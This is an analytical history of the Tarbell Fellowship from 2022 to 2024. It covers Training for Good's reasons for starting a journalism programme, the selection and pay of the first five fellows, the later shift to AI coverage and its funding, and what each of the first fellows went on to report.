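# The Tarbell Fellowship: its founding and its first cohort of journalists, 2022 to 2024

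## Why Training for Good started a journalism fellowship

The Tarbell Fellowship is a one-year programme that pays and trains people starting a career in journalism and helps them into newsrooms. Cillian Crosson launched it in September 2022 at Training for Good, a small careers charity, and its first fellows worked in 2023. Crosson recruited them to cover several world problems, although the organisation that now runs the fellowship is called the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. In his first call for applications, posted under his username on the EA Forum, a discussion site, he sought journalists "interested in covering important topics such as global poverty and existential risks" (Cillian_, 2022, *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open (one-year journalism programme)*). Neither this post nor NYU Journalism's *Tarbell Fellow* (2022), which advertised the fellowship to students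 in New York a week later, mentioned AI. Aspiring AI reporters could have applied, since Training for Good already counted AI among the existential risks, but the programme only began to ask for AI journalists when it recruited for 2024.

The choice of subjects comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its members tend to compare problems by how much is at stake, how far extra effort would help and how few people are already working on them. Factory farming, global poverty and existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, all rank high by these criteria. Ogar (2022), in *Tarbell Fellowship 2023 for Early-career Journalists (up to $50,000)*, relayed the fellowship's pitch on all three: "Relative to their importance, these issues receive much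 less attention than they deserve." A year later, in its call for 2024, the Tarbell Fellowship repeated that sentence word for word about the dangers of AI.

The fellowship is named after Ida Tarbell, an American reporter who investigated Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's oil company, in the early 1900s. The US government later prosecuted the company under antitrust law and the Supreme Court upheld its break-up, according to the National Women's Hall of Fame's *Ida Tarbell*. She is a fitting namesake for a programme that aims to change policy through reporting. But her biographer Kathleen Brady writes that Tarbell had hoped to see Rockefeller ruined as a businessman and, when he wasn't, doubted that she had achieved very much.

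### A charity in search of a programme

Training for Good was not founded to work on journalism. Crosson, Jan-Willem van Putten and Steve Thompson met in 2021 on Charity Entrepreneurship's incubation programme, which trains people for two months to found charities and gives seed grants to the teams it backs. The programme had over 2,000 applications that year and launched five charities. Training for Good received $175,000, the largest grant of the five. Crosson had studied mathematics and English literature and taught in a primary school. Van Putten had worked as a management consultant and directed EA Netherlands, the Dutch effective altruism organisation. Thompson, who joined half-time, had trained corporate staff for over ten years. None of the three listed any newsroom experience when they introduced themselves.

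At its launch, Training for Good argued that the effective altruism movement had more money than skilled people to use it, while many of its 6,000 or more committed members could not find useful work to do. The founders thought training might help with both problems. They scored more than forty ideas for courses, giving 17% of the weight to how easily they could measure the results and 14% to how soon they would learn them. They picked four: salary negotiation for people who take well-paid jobs in order to donate, careers in the civil service, an introduction to effective altruism for senior professionals, and grantmaking. They called the first year an exploration and gave themselves until September 2022 to see signs of impact. If they saw none, they would consider giving up on training or closing down.

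Training for Good ran about seven programmes and dropped six, explaining why in an update of November 2022. The grantmaking course, with about ten people, had gone badly, probably because most of them had no money to grant. The 35 people on the salary course rated their confidence in negotiating at 3 out of 5, up from 2.3, but the charity could not tell whether the course had done any good overall, since a better deal might keep someone in a job they ought to leave for direct work on a problem. The charity also dropped a contest in criticising the movement's own ideas, a bootcamp for would-be founders and a coaching scheme. Former trainees and interns took over the programme on policy careers, which had led to several job changes.

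The EU Tech Policy Fellowship was the programme that survived. It was for people who wanted to work on European technology policy, especially AI. Training for Good's *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* describes a part-time summer study group and a week of training in Brussels. Some fellows then spent about three months at a host organisation such as the Centre for European Policy Studies, on a stipend of €1,250 to €1,750 a month. Others got a month's stipend and help applying for jobs. The charity had agreed placements with the hosts before it took applications, and the hosts interviewed candidates. It believed that "breaking in" was the hard part of a policy career, and that a few months inside the right institution would give fellows the contacts and CV they needed.

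Twelve fellows started in June 2022. In its November update, Training for Good reported that it had placed seven of them in think tanks, but later in the same update it counted six on placements, four receiving help with applications and two pursuing other goals. It judged this programme far more valuable than anything else it had run and wanted to see whether the same format would work in other careers, so it tried journalism next.

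When Crosson opened applications for the journalism fellowship on 2 September, there was little evidence for copying the existing programme. Its fellows had said they were very likely to recommend it, giving an average score of 4.9 out of 5, and think tanks had taken them on. But the placements were due to run from September to December, so nobody could yet know whether they led to jobs. By the dates on the EA Forum's *Training for Good* page, the written rationale came on 15 November, more than ten weeks after applications opened. The founders did know in September that they could persuade serious institutions to take their fellows, which was more than most of their courses had shown.

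### From a first post to public debate

In November 2022, Training for Good set out its theory of change, an account of how its work should lead to the result it wanted. It argued that some careers, particularly in policy and journalism, could do a great deal of good but are unusually hard to enter, so talented people with altruistic motives pass them over because they lack a clear way in. In its view, this left the movement with too few people in these careers. The charity thought of members' jobs as a portfolio that should be spread across several paths, because returns diminish as more people crowd into one, nobody is certain which is best, and people suit different work. It therefore looked for people who were in their first five years of work or changing career, and provided money, a mentor, training and an entry-level position. It hoped they would go on to a permanent job and use it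 to make progress on one of the big problems.

The plan depends mostly on placing fellows in a first post. After a course, people have to find their own way into journalism, and many won't. Placing them directly removes that step. It should also let the charity see quickly whether the programme works, because a fellow either gets an offer of a full-time job or doesn't. Training for Good expected clear signs within about six months of starting a programme, but by August 2023 it was writing that successful career changes can take 18 months or more to show.

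The starting point also has a problem. Journalism seems to be hard to enter because too many people want to do it. *Journalism*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises on careers with social impact, describes the influential jobs as highly competitive and the American trade as shrinking, with employment forecast to fall 9% by 2031. If the number of newsroom jobs is more or less fixed, a fellow who gets one has taken it from someone else, probably someone able. The world then gains only the difference between what the fellow reports and what the other candidate would have reported. That difference could still be large, if the fellow writes about factory farming and the other candidate would have written about phones, but the argument depends on it being large, and a count of job offers doesn't measure it.

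Training for Good claimed that journalists can encourage the adoption of good policies, hold powerful people to account in public, and move readers to act. The subjects it named in the update were global poverty, animal welfare and existential risks. Its claims closely match the first three in the 80,000 Hours guide, down to the phrase "specific high-impact actions", by which the guide means things like donating or changing career. 80,000 Hours first published the guide in September 2022, the month of the call, and revised it the following year, so it is hard to say who borrowed from whom. The idea was older than either. 80,000 Hours' *What do journalists say about journalism as a high-impact career?* (2015) drew on interviews with three reporters who wrote about causes such as open borders and effective giving, and concluded that their impact was hard to quantify.

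80,000 Hours makes a fuller case for journalism in its guide than Training for Good did. It points to American coverage of surprise medical bills, which appears to have led to a law against them, and to reporting on Scott Pruitt, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who blamed "unrelenting attacks" when he resigned. It also acknowledges that these effects might have happened anyway, that Pruitt's successor held similar views, and that it struggled to find systematic studies of what journalism achieves. As an example of journalism that does harm, it cites a 2002 New York Times story that helped make the case for war by reporting on Iraq's supposed quest for nuclear weapons.

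According to the guide, new journalists usually don't choose what they cover, which is awkward for a scheme aimed at beginners. Editors assign their stories, and a reporter may need several years or an established specialism to get much say. In the first call, Cillian_ expected graduates to "bring their impact-focused perspective to major newsrooms". An entry-level job gets them into a newsroom, but it may be a good while before their perspective affects what the paper prints. Freelancers have more freedom but a precarious income, and a stipend does help with that. On the whole, the theory only makes sense as a bet on whole careers, which fits badly with the wish for answers in six months.

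### Whether it takes a journalist

The three founders came from outside journalism, but Training for Good wrote that excelling at such fellowships "does not seem to require expertise in the specific career paths". It described the work as mainly identifying suitable careers and openings, arranging placements, mentors and money, and vetting candidates. The founders expected to be unusually good at making these arrangements, and to become excellent at vetting by focusing on two careers.

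The EU fellowship partly supports this. Within about a year of founding the charity, a very small team had recruited a dozen people and found think tanks willing to host half of them. But the hosts had expertise, and they interviewed the candidates. The journalism fellowship began without that safeguard. In *Tarbell Fellowship Opens for Early-Career Journalists*, a notice of the 2022 call, Media Rights Agenda warned applicants that the programme was not tied to any news outlet and that fellows would have to work hard to gain experience. They could spend the stipend on freelancing, a newsroom placement or other journalism. The programme therefore lacked placements agreed in advance, which had looked like the most promising part of the EU model. NYU Journalism told students that the last stage of selection was an interview with a member of the fellowship's own team. The programme was to rely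 largely on its mentors, who had worked at places like the BBC and the Economist, for knowledge of journalism.

Three of the fellows were at TIME by August 2023, which counts in the founders' favour because it shows that outsiders could place people in a newsroom. But the founders' later hiring suggests that they came to want relevant experience as well as a talent for partnerships. Also in August 2023, Training for Good advertised for someone to teach journalists and policymakers about AI, preferably with three years' experience in AI governance. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has since listed a partnerships director with more than two decades at Bloomberg and an editor who came from the Economist. This doesn't show that the first year suffered for lack of such people.

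Training for Good could not infer from success with think tanks how the model would work in journalism, which values its independence from causes. Think tanks try to influence policy, so a fellow who wants AI regulated will fit in well enough, but an editor has reason to be wary of the same person. The American Press Institute advises news organisations to have a review process for money tied to a particular beat, especially where the funder has an interest in related policy. Training for Good had such an interest. Charity Entrepreneurship's 2023 profile *Training for Good* states the expectation that the fellowship's journalists will "encourage the adoption of effective regulation" of AI.

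Report for America, which also places young reporters in newsrooms, gives those newsrooms sole editorial control over the reporters' work under its *Statement of Principles*. Neither the September 2022 call for applicants nor the November update contains such a rule, although the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism now promises that the journalists it supports follow their own investigations and not its preferences. In the September call, Ogar instead asks applicants for both a commitment to improving the world and a desire to get at the truth of a story even where it conflicts with their beliefs. One reporter can meet both demands, since Ida Tarbell wanted Rockefeller out of business and Brady still credits her with setting the standard for investigative work based on evidence. But Tarbell worked for a magazine, and no outside charity had selected her for her commitment to a cause.

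## How fellows were chosen, trained and paid

Crosson's team chose its first fellows in the autumn of 2022. It looked for five qualities, listing a commitment to improving the world first, followed by a passion for journalism, excellent writing, an open mind and being "relentless", which included being able to withstand repeated rejection. In the call for applications of 2 September, Cillian_ asked for people with no more than five years' experience in journalism and offered a 15-minute conversation to anyone unsure about applying. Newsroom experience, or comparable work in law or research, was desirable but not necessary. There was no age limit, and according to fundsforNGOs, a site that lists grants, the fellowship expected that many of its most successful fellows might not have a degree.

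Applications closed on 9 October, just over five weeks after the call. Opportunities for Africans, another listings site, reproduced the list of five selection stages with the time each should take. Applicants first sent in a form, a CV and one to three writing samples, which was supposed to take less than an hour. Those who got through spent two to three hours on a short project about the topics they wanted to cover and how the fellowship would advance their career. They then answered questions about journalism in a recorded interview of about half an hour. In the fourth stage they wrote a short article in response to a prompt, again in two to three hours. The last stage was a live interview of up to an hour with one of the fellowship's staff. By these estimates, all five stages would take an applicant up to eight and a half hours.

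Over 950 people applied. In mid-November, with selection due to finish that month, Training for Good still expected to take up to ten. It ended up with five full-time fellows, or about one in 190 applicants. *Tarbell Fellowship 2024* (Cillian_, 2023) gives the number of fellows as seven but lists workplaces for only five. In a later application for funds, the Tarbell Fellowship counted "5 full-time fellows", so the other two, whose names are hard to find, may have been part-time or may have dropped out.

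The acceptance rate of one in 190 is only weak evidence of how good the fellows were. The first stage took less than an hour, people could apply from anywhere in the world, and the fellowship paid a year's income. Training for Good gave only the total number of applicants, so it's unclear how many of the 950 were serious candidates. The total also seems slightly at odds with the charity's view that altruistic people pass over journalism because they lack a way in. A paid way in may have attracted hundreds of such people, or most of the applicants may simply have wanted to be journalists.

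### Oxford, then a year online

The fellowship was full-time and ran from 1 March 2023 to 29 February 2024. It was to open with two weeks in Oxford, where fellows would hear guest speakers, attend workshops and meet people at events there and in London, with their travel and accommodation paid. The rest was remote. Fellows were to meet online every week for training in good practice, expert talks and assignments. Each would also have a mentor, an experienced journalist who would call once a fortnight, criticise their work, press them to set and meet goals, and introduce them to useful people.

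Training for Good described the mentors only by where they had worked, listing the BBC, the Economist, the New York Times and Future Perfect, a section of Vox that grew out of effective altruist ideas. The mentors' names and a syllabus for the weekly sessions are hard to find, so it is difficult to judge how much journalism a beginner would have learned. The advertised training seems to have covered journalism in general. The charity did not offer the 2023 fellows a course on AI, poverty or animal welfare, and presumably relied on choosing people who already knew their subject.

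The fellowship was remote, so it could recruit from around the world, but it strongly encouraged fellows to move to an international journalism hub for the year. This is sensible advice if a beginner's main difficulty is getting to know editors. It also suggests the team did not think a weekly video call would be enough.

The programme did not originally include newsroom placements, but Training for Good placed four of the five fellows in newsrooms and helped the fifth to freelance. This may be why it decided to promise every fellow a placement the following year.

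### What a fellow cost

The stipends ranged from $35,000 to $50,000 (roughly $2,900 to $4,200 a month), depending on where fellows lived and their personal circumstances. Stipends for five people come to between $175,000 and $250,000, before the cost of staff, mentors and the fortnight in Oxford.

This was expensive by the charity's own standards. In 2023, its EU policy fellows could get up to $2,250 a month for at most six months. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports organisations that build the effective altruism movement, gave $114,411 towards that programme. *June 2023*, the fund's report on its grants, says most of the money paid for eight graduates to work at think tanks and some paid for a retreat (Barnes and Zhang, 2023). The whole grant comes to about $14,300 per graduate. A journalism fellow therefore cost around two and a half to three and a half times as much in stipend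 alone. The longer programme explains much of the difference, but a donor choosing between the two would want to know whether a journalist's career was worth that much more.

The same fund made a much larger grant of $593,334 in October 2022, which paid for Training for Good's staff and trainees as a whole, not just the journalism programme. Trace, a public database of AI safety grants, lists the whole amount on its page for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which did not exist at the time. Stipends for five fellows at the top rate would have used 42% of the grant. Ten fellows would have needed between $350,000 and $500,000, which is most of it. The charity didn't say why it stopped at five, but it may have been because of this expense, or because it found only five people it wanted.

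### The turn to AI

In its November 2022 update, Training for Good still described the fellowship as covering its original range of subjects. In an advertisement for new staff, dated 3 August 2023 on the EA Forum's *Training for Good* page, it described the fellowship as a programme for journalists interested in covering AI. It had adapted parts of the advertisement from the November update, in which it had written that more and more people were interested in effective altruism but that many were unclear how to contribute. In the advertisement, it used nearly the same words about people interested in working on AI.

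The new round opened within a month. fundsforNGOs' *Applications open for Tarbell Fellowship Programme 2023* (2023), a notice dated 1 September, gave a deadline of 1 October. In another version of the call, which Opportunities for Africans copied, the deadline was 15 October and the fellowship ran from January to December 2024. By 28 September, when Crosson announced the round on the EA Forum, he had moved the deadline to 5 November and the start to March. The team seems to have still been working out the design. One version with an October deadline promised a placement at a major newsroom but kept the old line about spending the stipend on freelancing.

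The programme that Crosson announced began with eight weeks of remote study, at about ten hours a week, on how AI works and how governments and companies might govern it. Fellows would then go to Oxford for two weeks and spend nine months covering AI at a major newsroom. In its funding application, the Tarbell Fellowship scheduled the course for March to May 2024, Oxford for 17 to 28 June, and the placements for July to the following March, probably on a technology or politics desk. It would introduce fellows to outlets and arrange interviews, and each match would depend on the fellow's skills and the newsroom's needs. Fortnightly calls with a mentor no longer appeared among the benefits, though fellows may have needed them less with an editor in the same newsroom.

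The placement fixed the main weakness of the first design, but the plan for funding it changed. In August, Training for Good had planned to cover the first six months of the fellowship and have the outlets cover the remaining three to six. By late September, Cillian_ was offering a stipend of up to $50,000 for the length of the placement, with details to vary by outlet. The Tarbell Fellowship later called this "up to $50,000 pro rata", which would come to $37,500 for nine months if $50,000 was the annual rate. The change probably made placements easier to arrange, because outlets could take on a reporter for free. It also made a placement weaker evidence of a fellow's ability, since an editor who has to find half a salary must really want the person.

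The team also changed its selection criteria, replacing a commitment to improving the world with "AI expertise" at the top of the list and leaving the other four qualities almost unchanged. Crosson expected many fellows to come from technology journalism, machine learning research or AI governance. He was still recruiting on the effective altruism movement's forum, in a post addressed to people who wanted to reduce the risks from advanced AI, so the older requirement may still have applied in practice.

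He said the programme was needed because people with this concern were neglecting journalism as a career. He argued that AI could become a catastrophic risk as it advanced, because researchers might lose control of it, malicious people might use it as a weapon, and persuasive misinformation might undermine democracy. He expected much the same of journalists as before, except that they would now draw attention to AI safety standards and hold the AI companies to account.

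These reasons support covering AI, but they don't explain why the fellowship should stop covering other topics. Crosson didn't argue that global poverty and factory farming had become smaller problems or that the fellows working on them had done badly. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks after the November update, and the surge of public interest that followed may well have contributed to the decision, though he did not mention it. There was also a practical advantage, since one person could now design the AI training for both this fellowship and the EU one.

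The Tarbell Fellowship planned to take five fellows again in 2024. It estimated a 60% chance that, in five years' time, at least one of them would be working at a major newsroom with at least a fifth of their writing about AI. That forecast is modest given the programme's cost, but reasonable if one well-placed reporter can justify the money spent on the other four.

The fellowship has kept the same format, though the course is now longer and the summit shorter. *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026) describes a ten-week course, a one-week summit, now held in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a nine-month placement. Early-career fellows receive $60,000 to $80,000, so the lowest stipend is now higher than the highest was in 2023.

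### Whether the money came first

In September 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to effective altruism that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant to Training for Good for the fellowship. The grant also went towards the charity's general running costs and let one of the then-current fellows stay on for longer. Open Philanthropy first listed the grant at $575,000. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists it at $999,000 and notes that the amount was updated in February 2025. It isn't clear whether the extra $424,000 was new money or a correction, so the higher figure may not be what anyone expected in 2023.

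The Tarbell Fellowship said in its funding application that it still needed $405,000 for its 2024 plans. About $305,000 was for operations and the rest of the fellowship's budget. Another $65,000 was for a conference in Oxford for up to 50 journalists covering AI, and $32,000 was for a pilot programme to train 10 to 20 other writers and edit their work.

Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as being for journalists interested in "emerging technologies (especially artificial intelligence)". Crosson used the same words in his September call, so the phrase about AI probably came from him and was not a condition of the grant. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under its work to build up the community of people trying to reduce global catastrophic risks.

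Training for Good was advertising an AI fellowship by 3 August and taking applications by 1 September. The grant was awarded some time in September, which suggests that the charity did not change the programme to suit the donor after winning the money.

They cannot show what Crosson and Open Philanthropy had already discussed by August. Grantmakers usually take weeks or months to decide, and the charity was willing to announce plans before its funding was final. It promised stipends in September 2022, and the EA Infrastructure Fund's large grant came in October. If the charity was already talking to Open Philanthropy in the summer of 2023, it could have narrowed the programme in the hope of a grant.

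Training for Good had some reason to look for a new donor. Barnes and Zhang warned that the EA Infrastructure Fund was short of money and might have to turn down about $3.5 million of worthwhile grants over six months. Charity Entrepreneurship estimated Training for Good's shortfall for 2023 at $167,000. A grantmaking team concerned with global catastrophes would also have been more likely to fund reporters covering AI than malaria. Still, the charity already had its EU fellowship, so it hardly needed a donor to interest it in AI.

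## Where the five fellows worked and what they reported

The first fellows worked under the original, broad remit and reported on subjects from tuberculosis drugs to nuclear treaties. Three worked at TIME, the American news magazine, and one at Coda Story, a non-profit news site. The fifth freelanced for the New Yorker. The programme published little about them. In its funding application, the Tarbell Fellowship listed only four of the five fellows, by first name (Anna, Mathias, Will and Yasmin), with a line or two on what each was doing next.

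### The AI reporter

Will Henshall covered AI at TIME. His Open Philanthropy staff profile, *Will Henshall*, lists a chemistry degree from Oxford, a master's in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School and a job at the consultancy Bain & Company, but no newsroom job before TIME. Training for Good had designed the fellowship for people like him, who had useful knowledge but no obvious way into journalism.

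On 2 August 2023, TIME published Henshall's *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, in which he argued that progress is fairly predictable because it depends on computing power, data and algorithms. Training the Perceptron Mark I, a neural network from 1957, took around 700,000 operations, while training GPT-4 took an estimated 21 septillion (21 followed by 24 zeros). Computing had been getting cheaper for decades, but developers only began spending heavily on larger systems from about 2010. Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research group Epoch, told Henshall that this was when developers realised that bigger models didn't bring the diminishing returns they had expected. Epoch had also found that every nine months, better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the computing budget.

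Data looked like the main constraint, since Epoch's researchers predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026, though Sevilla thought they would find a way around the shortage. Henshall also quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who said there was plenty of data left, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who saw perhaps a 10% chance that a shortage would interrupt progress. Henshall concluded that experts expected AI to keep improving rapidly for at least the next few years.

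AI has kept improving rapidly, so the forecast has held up. The story also explains a technical subject clearly for readers of a general magazine. But everyone Henshall quoted on the outlook worked either at Epoch or at an AI company, and none of them thought progress would stall. He ended with Amodei's warning to the US Senate that AI might soon give many people dangerous scientific knowledge, which would let more of them "wreak havoc". Crosson cited the same danger as a reason for training AI journalists when he opened the next round in September. Amodei had testified only the week before the story ran, and any reporter on the subject might have used his warning, so the overlap doesn't show that the fellowship put it in the story.

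By early 2024, Henshall was often writing about AI policy. TIME's *Will Henshall* lists his articles from February to May. On 7 February, he reported that Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic adviser to President Biden, would lead the new US AI Safety Institute. He next reported that some experts thought Europe might have left it too late to build its own AI, and that smaller economies might do better to share in the power of the leaders in AI. Two weeks after the article on Kelly, he interviewed members of a new AI task force in the House of Representatives about their priorities and where the two parties agreed.

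Several of his stories on the risks of AI came out after 29 February, when the fellowship year was due to end. On 6 March he described new techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from AI models, to prevent people from using the models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. On 21 March, in "Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI", he reported that governments and companies were relying on safety tests that were far from ready. He also covered a surge in American military spending on AI and, on 30 April, a sharp rise in companies' spending on lobbying over AI policy in Washington, with the technology giants spending the most. Crosson hoped his journalists would help to hold AI companies to account, and stories like these could do that.

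Thirteen of the twenty articles on TIME's list are about AI. The others include advice on photographing a solar eclipse and a piece on how much five people tipped in a week.

Henshall could stay at TIME into the spring because he had outside funding. The Tarbell Fellowship reported that the money was philanthropic and that he would cover risks from AI. Open Philanthropy's grant paid for one fellow's extension, probably Henshall's. Good Ventures doesn't name the fellow, but Henshall was still publishing as an editorial fellow in May, and the programme did not report outside funding for anyone else.

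In July 2024 he joined Open Philanthropy to work on AI governance and policy. Open Philanthropy had funded the fellowship while he was on it, and had probably paid for his last months of reporting. Training for Good could reasonably count his move as a good outcome for AI policy, but it is harder to count it as one for journalism, which was supposed to be the neglected career.

### World news at TIME

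TIME's page *Mathias Hammer* lists fifteen of his stories from 27 September to 12 December 2023, four of them mainly about nuclear weapons and arms control. On 6 October he reported that Russia was threatening to resume nuclear tests, which Western experts saw as an attempt to gain leverage over Ukraine. On 12 October he covered a bipartisan report to Congress that called for a dramatic overhaul of the American arsenal. In "The Collapse of Global Arms Control", on 13 November, he described how crucial Cold War treaties had fallen apart. His last story on the list was about an American centre that works to reduce the chance of nuclear war, while Russia was pulling out of arms control agreements.

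Nuclear war is a standard example of an existential risk, so these stories fit the first call for applicants. But Hamas attacked Israel ten days after the earliest story on the list, and eight of the fifteen stories are about the war that followed or its effects on the region. On 5 December, Hammer reported Amnesty International's finding that Israel had used American military equipment to kill 43 civilians in Gaza, possibly a war crime. The war was important, and a fellow on a world news desk could hardly have avoided it. But it was also one of the most heavily reported subjects in the world, and Training for Good had wanted to draw attention to problems that got too little.

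On 6 October he also covered a dispute in Congress over renewing PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme, which had saved more than 25 million lives. This may have been his most important subject that autumn by effective altruism's test of how much is at stake.

Semafor, an online news company, had hired Mathias Hammer by about the end of 2023. The Tarbell Fellowship reported that he expected to cover nuclear policy and national security there. He was still at Semafor in July 2025, at least a year and a half after leaving TIME, according to Semafor's *Mathias Hammer*, which lists his stories. Semafor gives his title as "Newsroom Fellow", so he may not have had a permanent job. Most of the stories are about war or diplomacy, including British sanctions against Russian spies, NATO's new target for defence spending and Israel's strikes on Iran. That is close to what he had planned to cover, though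 there is little about nuclear policy as such. A few stories, like one on Nippon Steel's takeover of US Steel, are on other subjects.

The fellow the programme calls Anna is Anna Gordon. The Org's *Anna Gordon*, a profile on a site that collects information about companies' staff, describes her as a TIME reporter and former Tarbell Fellow. She was already a journalist before the fellowship. According to Pulitzer Center's *Anna Gordon*, she graduated in 2021 from Columbia Journalism School, where her master's thesis was a podcast about a new cystic fibrosis drug. She published a freelance story on how the drug's high price had kept it out of Canada, then wrote daily stories about large investors for Chief Investment Officer magazine. According to The Org, Al Jazeera also published her story about mothers dying in childbirth in rural Kenya, which she reported with the support of a Pulitzer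 Center fellowship.

Gordon started at TIME in May 2023. On 7 July she reported that the debts of low-income countries were reaching levels not seen in 25 years, and that China's rise as a lender was making it harder to relieve them. On 18 July she explained a deal between the drug company Johnson & Johnson and the Global Drug Facility, a non-profit, under which the company would not enforce its patents on a life-saving tuberculosis drug. Both stories fit the programme's aim of getting more coverage of global poverty, and the second continued her earlier work on the price of medicines.

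These were a small part of what she wrote. TIME's *Anna Gordon* lists sixteen stories from her first summer, including one about the lost Titan submersible, one about a diamond that India's prime minister gave to Jill Biden and one about a Serbian style of basketball. She shared a byline with Billy Perrigo on the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act, which would ban real-time facial recognition and require more transparency. She also wrote about five people who had caught malaria in Florida and Texas, the first such cases in the United States for 20 years. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in Africa, but this is rarely news because it happens every year, and the fellowship couldn't change that by placing someone who cared about global health in a newsroom.

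According to The Org, Gordon interviewed relatives of Israeli hostages while she was still an editorial fellow. TIME then hired her as a reporter, and she interviewed Senator Bernie Sanders about drug prices. The Tarbell Fellowship reported that she expected to cover global development throughout her career. TIME now says she was a reporter in its London bureau, so she has since left. She is the clearest example among the five of the plan working, because she went from a fellowship to a placement and then to a job in the same newsroom. But she had a journalism degree from Columbia and some daily reporting experience, so she might well have found a similar job without the fellowship.

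### Coda and the New Yorker

Avi Ackermann was the fellow at Coda Story. His undated profile there, *Avi Ackermann*, describes him as a Tarbell Fellow reporting from New York, with a degree in linguistics from the University of Texas at Austin. He had earlier written about the Uyghur crisis for The China Project. Cillian_ wrote on 28 September 2023 that one fellow was then at Coda, and the next cohort did not start until 2024, so Ackermann was in the first cohort.

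His stories for Coda are hard to find, and it isn't clear which subject he covered. The programme didn't say what he did next, perhaps only because he had nothing settled when it applied for funds. Charity Entrepreneurship also left him out when it listed Training for Good's achievements, though it mentioned the three placements at TIME and the freelancer at the New Yorker.

That freelancer, Yasmin Rafiei, was probably the most accomplished of the five when she started. According to Type Media Center's *Yasmin Rafiei*, she was a Rhodes scholar and Stanford medical student who had advised Canada's COVID task force, worked as an analyst at Chatham House, a think tank in London, and written for the Guardian and Foreign Policy. She was also a reporter in residence at Berkeley's Investigative Reporting Program.

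In 2022 the New Yorker published her investigation of nursing homes owned by private equity firms. She spent 18 months on it, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Private Equity Investment in Nursing Homes*, and focused on St. Joseph's Home for the Aged in Richmond, Virginia, which had gone up for sale in October 2019. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor, mentored her through a program that pays medical students to do research.

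The Tarbell Fellowship counted this investigation among its fellows' successes and said it was "likely to result in major legislative change", but did not explain which law might change or why. The fellowship can't take credit for the piece, because Rafiei published it before the first fellows started. Although the application gives the year, a donor skimming it might easily have taken the investigation for a result of the programme.

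During the fellowship, Rafiei worked on an article about intimate partner violence for the New Yorker, which the programme described as upcoming. She seems to have brought this subject with her too, since Type Media Center had made her an Ida B. Wells Fellow in 2022 to report on preventing domestic homicide. The Center for Health Journalism's undated profile, *Yasmin Rafiei*, describes her as a former Tarbell Fellow still working on a domestic violence feature for the magazine. It is unclear whether the New Yorker has published it.

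A delay would not be surprising, because the nursing home investigation took longer than the whole fellowship. The fellowship may have helped her most by providing a year's income, since few newsrooms would pay a young reporter to spend that long on one story. Her project also shows that Crosson's team interpreted its remit broadly in the first year, because intimate partner violence was not among the problems the team had named when it asked for applicants.

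### Two hires and the forecast

Henshall is the only one of the five known to have mainly covered AI. Hammer, Gordon and Rafiei mainly covered other subjects, as the programme had recruited them to do. Ackermann's main subject is uncertain.

Around the end of 2023, the programme reported that two of its fellows had newsroom jobs, Gordon at TIME and Hammer at Semafor. Henshall was reporting on philanthropic money and Rafiei was freelancing. According to Charity Entrepreneurship, Training for Good had forecast that it would move two to four journalists into full-time roles at major news outlets in 2023. Two hires would meet the low end of that forecast, but only if Hammer's position at Semafor counts as a full-time role at a major outlet. In its forecasts for 2024, the Tarbell Fellowship defined a major newsroom as one with at least five million readers a month, but it had set no such threshold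 for 2023.

The forecast may also have been easier to make than it looks. Charity Entrepreneurship published it in a profile that already mentioned the three placements at TIME and the opening of applications for 2024. If Training for Good made or revised the forecast that autumn, rather than earlier in the year, it already knew that most of the cohort was working in a newsroom.

Training for Good also expected the journalists it placed to "positively shape the public discourse on AI". Newsrooms hired two of them, but neither covered AI as a main subject, so the hires are weak evidence in favor of the AI fellowship that followed.

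The charity preferred to count career changes after adjusting for what people would have done anyway. By that measure, Gordon's job and Rafiei's freelancing count for less, because both were already working journalists. The fellowship probably made the most difference to Henshall, who moved from consulting and public policy into a newsroom and stayed for about a year.

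## How effective altruists, funders and the press judged the fellowship

Hardly anyone outside Training for Good seems to have judged the fellowship publicly before 2025. Crosson's launch post of September 2022, published under the name Cillian_, scored 81 points on the EA Forum and drew no comments. Probably fewer than 81 people voted for it, since established users' votes count for more, and they may have done so only to help job seekers see it.

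The charity's November 2022 update got one comment, from a reader who admired the team for testing ideas quickly and having the courage to drop weak programmes. The praise was for the charity as a whole, and the journalism fellowship hadn't started yet. When Crosson opened the 2024 round, one person replied that it seemed like a great opportunity and that it was now on a jobs board for effective altruists. Nobody in the comments asked why the fellowship now covered only AI.

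Press coverage from the first two years is just as thin. The early notices, such as those from NYU Journalism and Ogar, are listings for job seekers that mostly repeat the fellowship's description of itself. Media Rights Agenda's was among the most critical, warning that fellows would not be guaranteed a place in a newsroom. News stories from 2023 that assess the programme are hard to find, which isn't surprising for a programme that had only five fellows and had not yet caused controversy.

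### The reviews that Training for Good planned

In November 2022, Training for Good planned an external review of its work for the second half of 2023, partly to guard against its own motivated reasoning, and intended to publish it by default. The findings would help it decide whether to expand, maintain or close each programme, and which careers to focus on. If the EU fellowship did far better than the journalism one, for example, the charity might favour policy over communications in future.

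The charity planned to measure its success in several ways. The simplest was to count relevant career changes, which it called a proxy. It would also try to put a value on the "impact moments" that past fellows reported, and check its progress against its strategic goals. The most ambitious was to estimate lifetime impact by taking the good a fellow was likely to do over a career, subtracting what the fellow would have done without the programme, and crediting itself with part of the difference. If a fellow would do ten units of good with the fellowship and six without it, and the fellowship was responsible for half of the difference, the charity would claim two.

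That is the right question, but I doubt anyone could have answered it for a journalist one year into the job. Both lifetime figures would have been guesses that depended mostly on how much good the evaluator thought journalism does in general.

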